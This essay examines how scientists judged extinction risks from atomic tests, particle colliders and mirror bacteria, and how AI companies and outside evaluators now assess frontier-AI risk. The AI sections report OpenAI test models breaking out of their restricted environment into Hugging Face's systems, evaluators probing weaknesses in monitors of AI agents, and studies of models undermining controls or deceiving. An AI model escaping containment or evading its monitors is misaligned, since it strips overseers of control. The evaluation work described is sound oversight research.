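Extinction risk cannot be measured by repeated trials, the way a foundry tests the strength of steel castings. A few groups of scientists have still had to work out whether their own experiments might cause an extinction. They did most of the checking themselves, because hardly anyone else could, and enough of their reasoning is now public to show where it was careful and where it was not.

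### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, American physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller were studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger explosion by fusing light atoms. Teller noticed that the heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each reaction released enough energy to cause more, the fire would spread around the world. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) recounts that Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than run such a risk. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller also took it to Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division. Further calculations soon persuaded the group, including Teller, that the air would not burn.

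The best-known account of the reasoning is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, but the electrons in hot air radiate energy away, and most of that radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react and that all the energy from the reactions would stay where it was released.

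Even on those assumptions, the losses always exceeded the gains, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They concluded in the abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They were less certain on the last page, where they allowed a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way and called for further work.

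The physicists were right. In 1975 a radiation physicist, H. C. Dudley, publicly called for someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. His call apparently prompted two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory to publish an analysis in 1979 that ruled out a spreading reaction in the air or the sea. They found that the oceans could burn only if the water held about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

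How the wartime group reached its answer is harder to defend. Ord points out that secrecy ruled out any external review and that the scientists wanted the bomb for their country, which could have biased them. He suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the best case for stopping and another to analyse the problem from scratch. Physicists who already had clearance could have staffed both teams, so secrecy did not prevent this.

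It also seems that no one settled how small the chance of catastrophe had to be. In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. But Kent suspects that Compton did regard a risk of that size as just about acceptable. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Deciding whether to accept that is risk management, and Compton's knowledge of physics gave him no special authority over it.

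### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, and *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, puts the central estimate at about 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers at Los Alamos had assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

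Ord argues that the chance of a serious error in the ignition calculation needed to be below 1 per cent. He doubts it was, because the same community later made a serious error on a problem it had studied for longer and understood better.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ignition report. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so they could err in either direction. The ignition report assumed the worst about nitrogen, so it was unlikely to underestimate how fast nitrogen would react. But the Bravo error came from dismissing a reaction that turned out to matter, and worst-case assumptions about one reaction don't protect against another that nobody has considered. The three physicists had left that possibility open on their last page.

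### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a machine that smashes gold nuclei together, and some readers of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned another speculative possibility, a "strangelet", which is a hypothetical speck of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might convert every nucleus it touched into the same kind of matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek thought this implausible, and theory gave reasons to doubt each condition.

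The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, quotes another of the four, Robert Jaffe, who called the safety question "absurd" and explained that ignoring it would have hurt the laboratory's reputation. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the physicists argued that theory alone was enough to exclude the danger. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

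Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, examined what the Moon's survival proved about the collider's safety. On one set of cautious assumptions, it showed only that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth was no more than about one in 10,000. The panel had said this left "a comfortable margin of error". The figure was an upper limit, so the real risk could have been zero, but on its own the limit allowed for some 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, the panel refined the limit to one in 100,000, removed the word "comfortable" and said that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised review, and its website still linked to the original in 2003.

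A second team, at the European laboratory CERN, also concluded that the machine could run safely, in their case for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this did not follow, because the team's upper limit on the risk, about two in a billion per year, would add up to one expected catastrophe over that time.

The reviewers made these mistakes even though they understood the particle physics. They misread their own probabilities and had not thought much about how large a risk is tolerable when everyone might die. Kent compared the collider with British rules on radiation and concluded that, to be consistent with them, its risk should be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year. He wanted society to agree on such limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. Kent was nearly such an expert himself. He understood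 the physics and did not work on the collider, but CERN, which was planning a similar experiment, helped to fund his research.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at much higher energies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which the collider's managers published, relied heavily on cosmic rays. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10^17 collisions over its planned lifetime. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The equivalent of the whole experiment has therefore already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

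Cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth are an imperfect test of the LHC's safety. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the planet. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a product of their collisions could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Most physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once, but nobody has observed this. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to trap a fast-moving black hole. They found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of stars, whose age and magnetic fields made them suitable. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should already have made some inside these white dwarfs, and the black holes should have destroyed them.

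Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects to the choice of reviewers. The five people who wrote the safety report all belonged to CERN's theory division when it first appeared. One was Mangano, so he helped to review his own argument. The wording also became more confident as the papers moved up through CERN, although the evidence had not changed. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance". The safety report wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN policy committee then declared that the work excluded any possibility of harm.

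The physicists replied that their case did not depend on trust in CERN, because other scientists could check the observations and calculations. The American Physical Society's particle physics division and Britain's Institute of Physics both endorsed the report. Both bodies had an interest in the field's success, but their members could also have made their names by finding a serious error.

One outsider, Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist working for the German government, argued in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (2008) that some risk remained. Within three weeks, Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that Plaga's scenario was inconsistent. They did not respond to a second objection, that very small black holes might slip through white dwarfs too. Plaga revised the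 paper but kept its conclusion. The exchange shows that an outsider with the right training could get a quick reply, but that the experiment's defenders could choose which objections to answer.

John Ellis, who co-wrote the safety report, told colleagues that the best answer to critics was to get the machine working. It has since run for years without harm, which rules out the quicker disaster scenarios but not the slowest. In one case Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take at least 300,000 years to consume it.

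### When the argument itself may be wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Anyone relying on the report also needs to allow for the chance that the argument is unsound:

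P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report contains an argument that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and that catastrophe would follow in one in a thousand of the flawed cases. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

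The chance that a scientific argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN team's paper on strangelets took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. It did contain a gap, because it ignored that an extinction would leave nobody to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap and repaired it in 2005, after the Brookhaven machine had been running for five years.

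Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that without any plausible mechanism for catastrophe, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but the result for colliders depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed, and they admit that nobody knows. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make the experiment dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected argument still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

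Several arguments are much safer than one, provided that they do not fail together. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for using three. The first is that black holes should evaporate. The second is that, if they do not, they should keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. If that argument also fails, the survival of the dense stars limits how dangerous black holes could be. If each argument had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would fail one time in a million. But the same two people assembled all three, using theories that most of their colleagues accept, so the arguments are probably not fully independent.

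This makes a separate assessor useful even if it knows no more than the maker. A second team no better than the first can still greatly reduce the risk of error if it makes different mistakes. It also helps if the second team's job is to find the first team's mistakes. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends having someone play devil's advocate, because scientists often ignore an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that is an alarmingly high chance of a global catastrophe.

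*The Black Hole Case* proposes courts as another kind of outside check. A judge cannot redo the physics but can ask how new the theory is, how well similar predictions have held up, and whether the reviewers were under pressure to agree. In Downer's account, the FAA does something similar when it cannot assess an engine directly and assesses the engineers instead. These questions would have exposed Mangano's double role at once. However, a judge who saw only the warning signs could not tell a flawed review from a sound one by the same people, and might stop much harmless research.

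### Mirror bacteria

The physicists were defending experiments they wanted to run. In December 2024, by contrast, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against a project that some of them had been working towards.

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but organisms use only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A "mirror" bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of individual proteins, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could be useful in drugs. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was trying to work out how to build a mirror cell. She stopped after studying the risks and co-wrote the warning.

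The authors at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be very dangerous. They changed their minds as they worked through what would limit such an organism. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria largely through molecules that fit together, and many of these would not fit a mirror cell. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. It might find enough to eat, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it from the environment. The group thought building one was at least a decade away. It recommended that scientists should not try, and that funders should not pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe.

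The builders of synthetic cells could not have reached this conclusion alone. They knew how close the technology was, but judging the danger also required knowledge of immunology, ecology and plant disease. The group included specialists in each of these fields, as well as Esvelt, who had thought through the misuse of gene drives. Few of its members can have fully understood both the technology and its effects, but together they had expertise in both. *Wired* had published an article in 2010 about the idea that mirror cells might be dangerous, but it took fourteen years for a group with the right mixture of knowledge to examine it in detail.

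Adamala's warning is more convincing than a reassurance from her would have been, because it went against her interests as a developer of the technology. But she gave up less than she would have by abandoning a finished product, since a mirror cell was years away and no company depended on it. Adamala and her co-authors also exempted research on mirror molecules. That may be the right place to draw the line, but it also lets some of them continue their own research.

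The warning has led mostly to meetings rather than rules. Scientists discussed it in February 2025 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and later that year in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that the danger was distant and that broad limits could block useful work. The main disagreement is now over how far research should be allowed to go. A mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, would help to produce drugs but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life when it set its Doomsday Clock, and complained that the world still had no plan to deal with it.

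### A tournament on extinction

These cases are too few to show whether specialists are generally good at judging such risks. The Forecasting Research Institute studied the question more systematically in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, biological, nuclear or climate risks, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so for the long-term questions the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

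The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were far apart.

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

For each cause, the experts are the people who specialised in it. Experts and superforecasters were closer on disasters short of extinction. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 20 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 9 per cent. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates.

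Selection probably explains some of the gap. The organisers recruited experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, which tend to attract people who already take that risk seriously. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

But a broader sample of AI researchers was nearly as worried. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Most of them build AI rather than study its dangers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey's question was vaguer than the tournament's and covered more outcomes, and only about 15 per cent of those invited replied. Still, the way the tournament recruited its experts probably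 does not fully explain their worry about AI.

In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts that had come due. Overall, neither group was significantly more accurate than the other. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Both groups had been too optimistic about some climate technologies.

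Specialist knowledge helped most with AI, where the technology was changing fast and past trends were a poor guide. This gives limited support to relying on people who know a technology from inside, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will become more capable may still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. The institute found no clear relation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, so the results don't show whether the pessimists or the optimists are more reliable.

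A follow-up study in 2024 brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the median worried participant put the chance of an extinction-level AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Disagreements about the next few years explained little of the gap. The two sides mostly disagreed about how quickly the world can change and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs, and more technical knowledge may not settle those questions.

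### Which experts to ask

Experts in a technology may not know the arguments about its dangers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The participants who worried least about catastrophe tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Yet 78 per cent of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

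Some sceptics might worry more if they read more about safety. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and those who find the first few arguments weak have little reason to continue. An engineer may also understand an idea without knowing its name, especially when the name comes from a small community. Even so, someone who has never met a central argument for a danger is poorly placed to dismiss it, and by that standard many AI experts have expertise in the technology but not in its risks.

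The people who study existential risk are an unusual group. Cremer and Kemp (2021), who both worked at leading institutes in the field, argue in *Democratising Risk* that existential risk research grew out of three beliefs: that humanity should use technology to transcend its biology, that more happy lives are always better, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three. A handful of wealthy donors also pay for much of the research. One of them, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by the end of 2021.

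Cremer and Kemp worry that values can enter an assessment unnoticed, much as policy choices did in the assessment of toxic chemicals, though they do not claim that unrepresentative people must be wrong. One influential definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach advanced technology. Under that definition, a world in which people lived well and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would be a catastrophe. An assessor who accepts it will see a much greater danger in slowing technology down than one who counts only deaths. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how extinction might happen from the ethics of what would be lost, and involve a wider range of researchers and the public.

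The tournament avoided part of this problem by asking only about extinction and mass death, which participants could forecast without agreeing on what makes the future valuable. It did less to address the narrow range of its experts. Recruiting more widely would help, but a randomly chosen citizen cannot estimate whether a mirror bacterium would survive in soil.

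## How AI companies, outside evaluators and governments divide the work

Most of the people who judge whether an advanced AI model could cause a catastrophe work for the company that built it. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. During 2026, a few of them began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and three American states passed laws on auditing or verifying AI. These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, so for now the best way to judge them is by who does the assessing, what those people can see and who can overrule them.

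### Judging risk inside the companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan is a physicist who helped show how language models improve as they grow. Few people know the technology better, but he also helps lead the research whose risks he judges. The officer works with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both answer to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, chooses some of the directors.

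Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the group to ask outside experts for their opinion but does not require it. The group that assesses the risks is therefore separate from the managers who decide, but both work for OpenAI.

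OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

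When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This unusual duty is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let the company restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, considers it the most important of them.

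In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an expert in both AI and its dangers, joined the committee. At OpenAI he had helped develop a standard method of training language models, and after leaving in 2021 he founded a research centre to study how AI might escape human control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control very soon, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also wanted the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. A board committee can act only on what it learns, and Boeing's managers had the same problem.

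Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King, have led one that reviews research and projects. Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, has led another on the safety of highly capable AI. Under the safety framework it published in 2025, these councils, or a compliance council at Google, could approve its plan for dealing with a model that reached a dangerous level of capability. The councils answer to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and through him to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general.

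Research leaders have helped to judge risk at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Kaplan at the former and Legg at the latter. They know the technology and probably have authority too, since a co-founder is harder to ignore than a safety manager hired from outside. But they do not have much distance from their company's plans. Their position is similar to that of the engineers who run Naval Reactors, except that Kaplan and Legg work for companies with competitors and customers.

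### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two trials of this arrangement. Researchers at the policy institute GovAI led the study, and both trials involved METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

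In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of how Anthropic's systems fit together. METR already had plenty of skilled people before March, so this is some evidence that access matters as much as skill.

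The second trial followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models that the company was testing internally broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put together the records they were reading, and they requested fuller ones. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

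In September Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic whether or not other companies did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

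| Start | Evaluators and company | Scale | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | METR at Anthropic | One person for three weeks | Covered only part of the monitoring of AI agents |
| July 2026 | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Six days on site | No access to the model involved |
| October 2026 | METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
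| November 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Limits on publishing what employees say |
| December 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No publishing of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's October arrangement comes closer to what the chief executives promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

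OpenAI moved more cautiously, publishing in September the four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable if publication would help someone exploit a weakness. The company's power to choose the areas is more serious, because even an honest assessor may never look at the worst problem if it falls outside them.

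OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team insisted on being free to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work.

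Apollo's most unusual limit is on what it can publish from conversations. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an evaluator that the company skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip or a misunderstanding. But insiders share much of what they know in conversation, and an engineer's account may be the only evidence of something the company never wrote down.

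Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how the nonprofit laboratory will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and other bad behaviour in OpenAI's models. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It acknowledges that this is not "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request to see more. Transluce takes no payment and can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings without redactions.

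Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use them to make training safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well be useful, but because OpenAI might one day own the company, it is not an independent check on OpenAI.

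Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had picked capable partners, but he did not think the pilots fulfilled Altman's promise. Other researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI could still widen access, and it has agreed with Transluce that they intend to follow up with a more complete assessment in early 2027. A pilot is also a sensible way to learn how to protect trade secrets while outsiders work inside the company, but for now OpenAI decides how much each assessor sees.

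### What the evaluators ask for

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of groups that test AI. Its letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no owner, payment or large commercial deal that ties them to the result.
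- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, access and findings, with temporary redactions only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not punish unflattering findings through lawsuits or the loss of funding.
- Evaluators should see and use whatever senior employees doing similar assessments can, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

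Transluce's pilot meets some of these conditions. Transluce has editorial control, can reach the board, and receives income that does not depend on its verdict. The pilot does not meet the condition on access, and its restrictions on publishing are wider than the forum would allow. OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private. Those results may be the most important, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

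Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises more doubts about independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same day as the forum's letter, announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a reason not to find that a leading model is too dangerous to sell. But the nonprofit evaluators have small staffs, and a large firm can hire and train people much faster. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

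Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators start with three subjects: how companies monitor their own AI agents, what restrictions they place on those agents, and whether models behave as their makers intend. They argue that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do comparable work, and that a company refusing a request should give the evaluator a specific reason. They also want evaluators to be present continuously, because models and their safeguards change too quickly for an annual visit.

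They also recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company would see it beforehand and could remove sensitive information, but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be formally responsible for responding. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. If that failed, a particularly serious concern would eventually go to the government, through a route that Boeing's engineers did not have.

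One option in the study would weaken this protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, to reassure nervous companies, contracts could let a company withdraw before an evaluator publishes. If companies withdrew mainly after bad findings, the published reports would be a misleadingly favourable selection. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing that the evaluator may still announce the withdrawal.

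The study also identifies a problem with leaving outside evaluation to companies' goodwill. A company that lets evaluators in may have to admit to mistakes and defend them in court, while one that keeps them out has nothing to explain. Openness would then put careful companies at a disadvantage to careless ones. This is a good argument for requiring every company to take part, even if the first volunteers were sincere.

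### Who pays the evaluators, and who hires them next

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's twelve member organisations are independent. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluation groups, and that staff move among the companies, charities and groups. Many of the groups have grown with money from the effective altruism movement. He compares this to oil companies' investors paying for environmental inspectors through a charity. He argues that the public may reasonably not trust the system even if every evaluator is honest.

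People involved in the forum replied by sending Bak-Coleman its rules on independence, a 19-page standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in it. The checklist has a question about whether an evaluator works for an AI company while evaluating it, but none about a recent job, past consulting or a pending offer. An evaluator on METR's pre-IPO assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question. The rules also don't expressly stop a company from controlling an evaluator that judges its rival. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025, though Bak-Coleman has no evidence that it controls the firm.

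METR had already answered a similar charge. Curi reported in September that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident was married to Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Others in the industry argued that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

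The reply about funding does not address the worry about future jobs. Patent examiners take no money from law firms either, yet they were more generous to firms that later hired them. The reply about expertise is stronger, because someone who has trained large models will know where to look for problems. Bak-Coleman criticizes connections and loose rules, but he does not show that any evaluator reached a wrong verdict. METR's March visit to Anthropic, at least, produced findings that the company is unlikely to have welcomed.

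The critics also disagree about which way the bias would go. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to be lenient, while one whose friends and funders believe AI may destroy humanity has a reason to overstate the risk. These pressures will not reliably cancel out, because an evaluator might exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still go easy on one company that seems more responsible than its rivals.

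Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Medical journals ask authors about interests from the past few years as well as current ones, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, mainly to keep trade secrets from reaching competitors, but the waiting periods would also give evaluators less reason to be lenient. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for its pilots. But a long waiting period might discourage good candidates, who are already scarce.

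### Licensed verifiers

Some American lawmakers want an independent verification organisation (IVO) to do some of this work. An IVO is a licensed private body that checks AI systems against set safety criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that support for the idea has run ahead of its design. They propose giving the main jobs to different bodies:

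- Lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent checks.
- IVOs test those systems and report what they find.
- An oversight body licenses the IVOs and makes sure they stay competent and honest.
- A separate fund pays them, so that no IVO depends on the company it is judging.

An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. For example, a company that objects to giving an IVO its training records would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides couldn't agree, the arbitrator would decide whether the alternative was good enough. If the records didn't exist or the company still withheld them, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a company could avoid an adverse finding by hiding information.

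The company could also dispute the findings themselves. The fund's administrator would then choose other IVOs to review them and pay for the review from a reserve. Paying from a separate fund resembles the central payments in Gujarat's reform of pollution audits.

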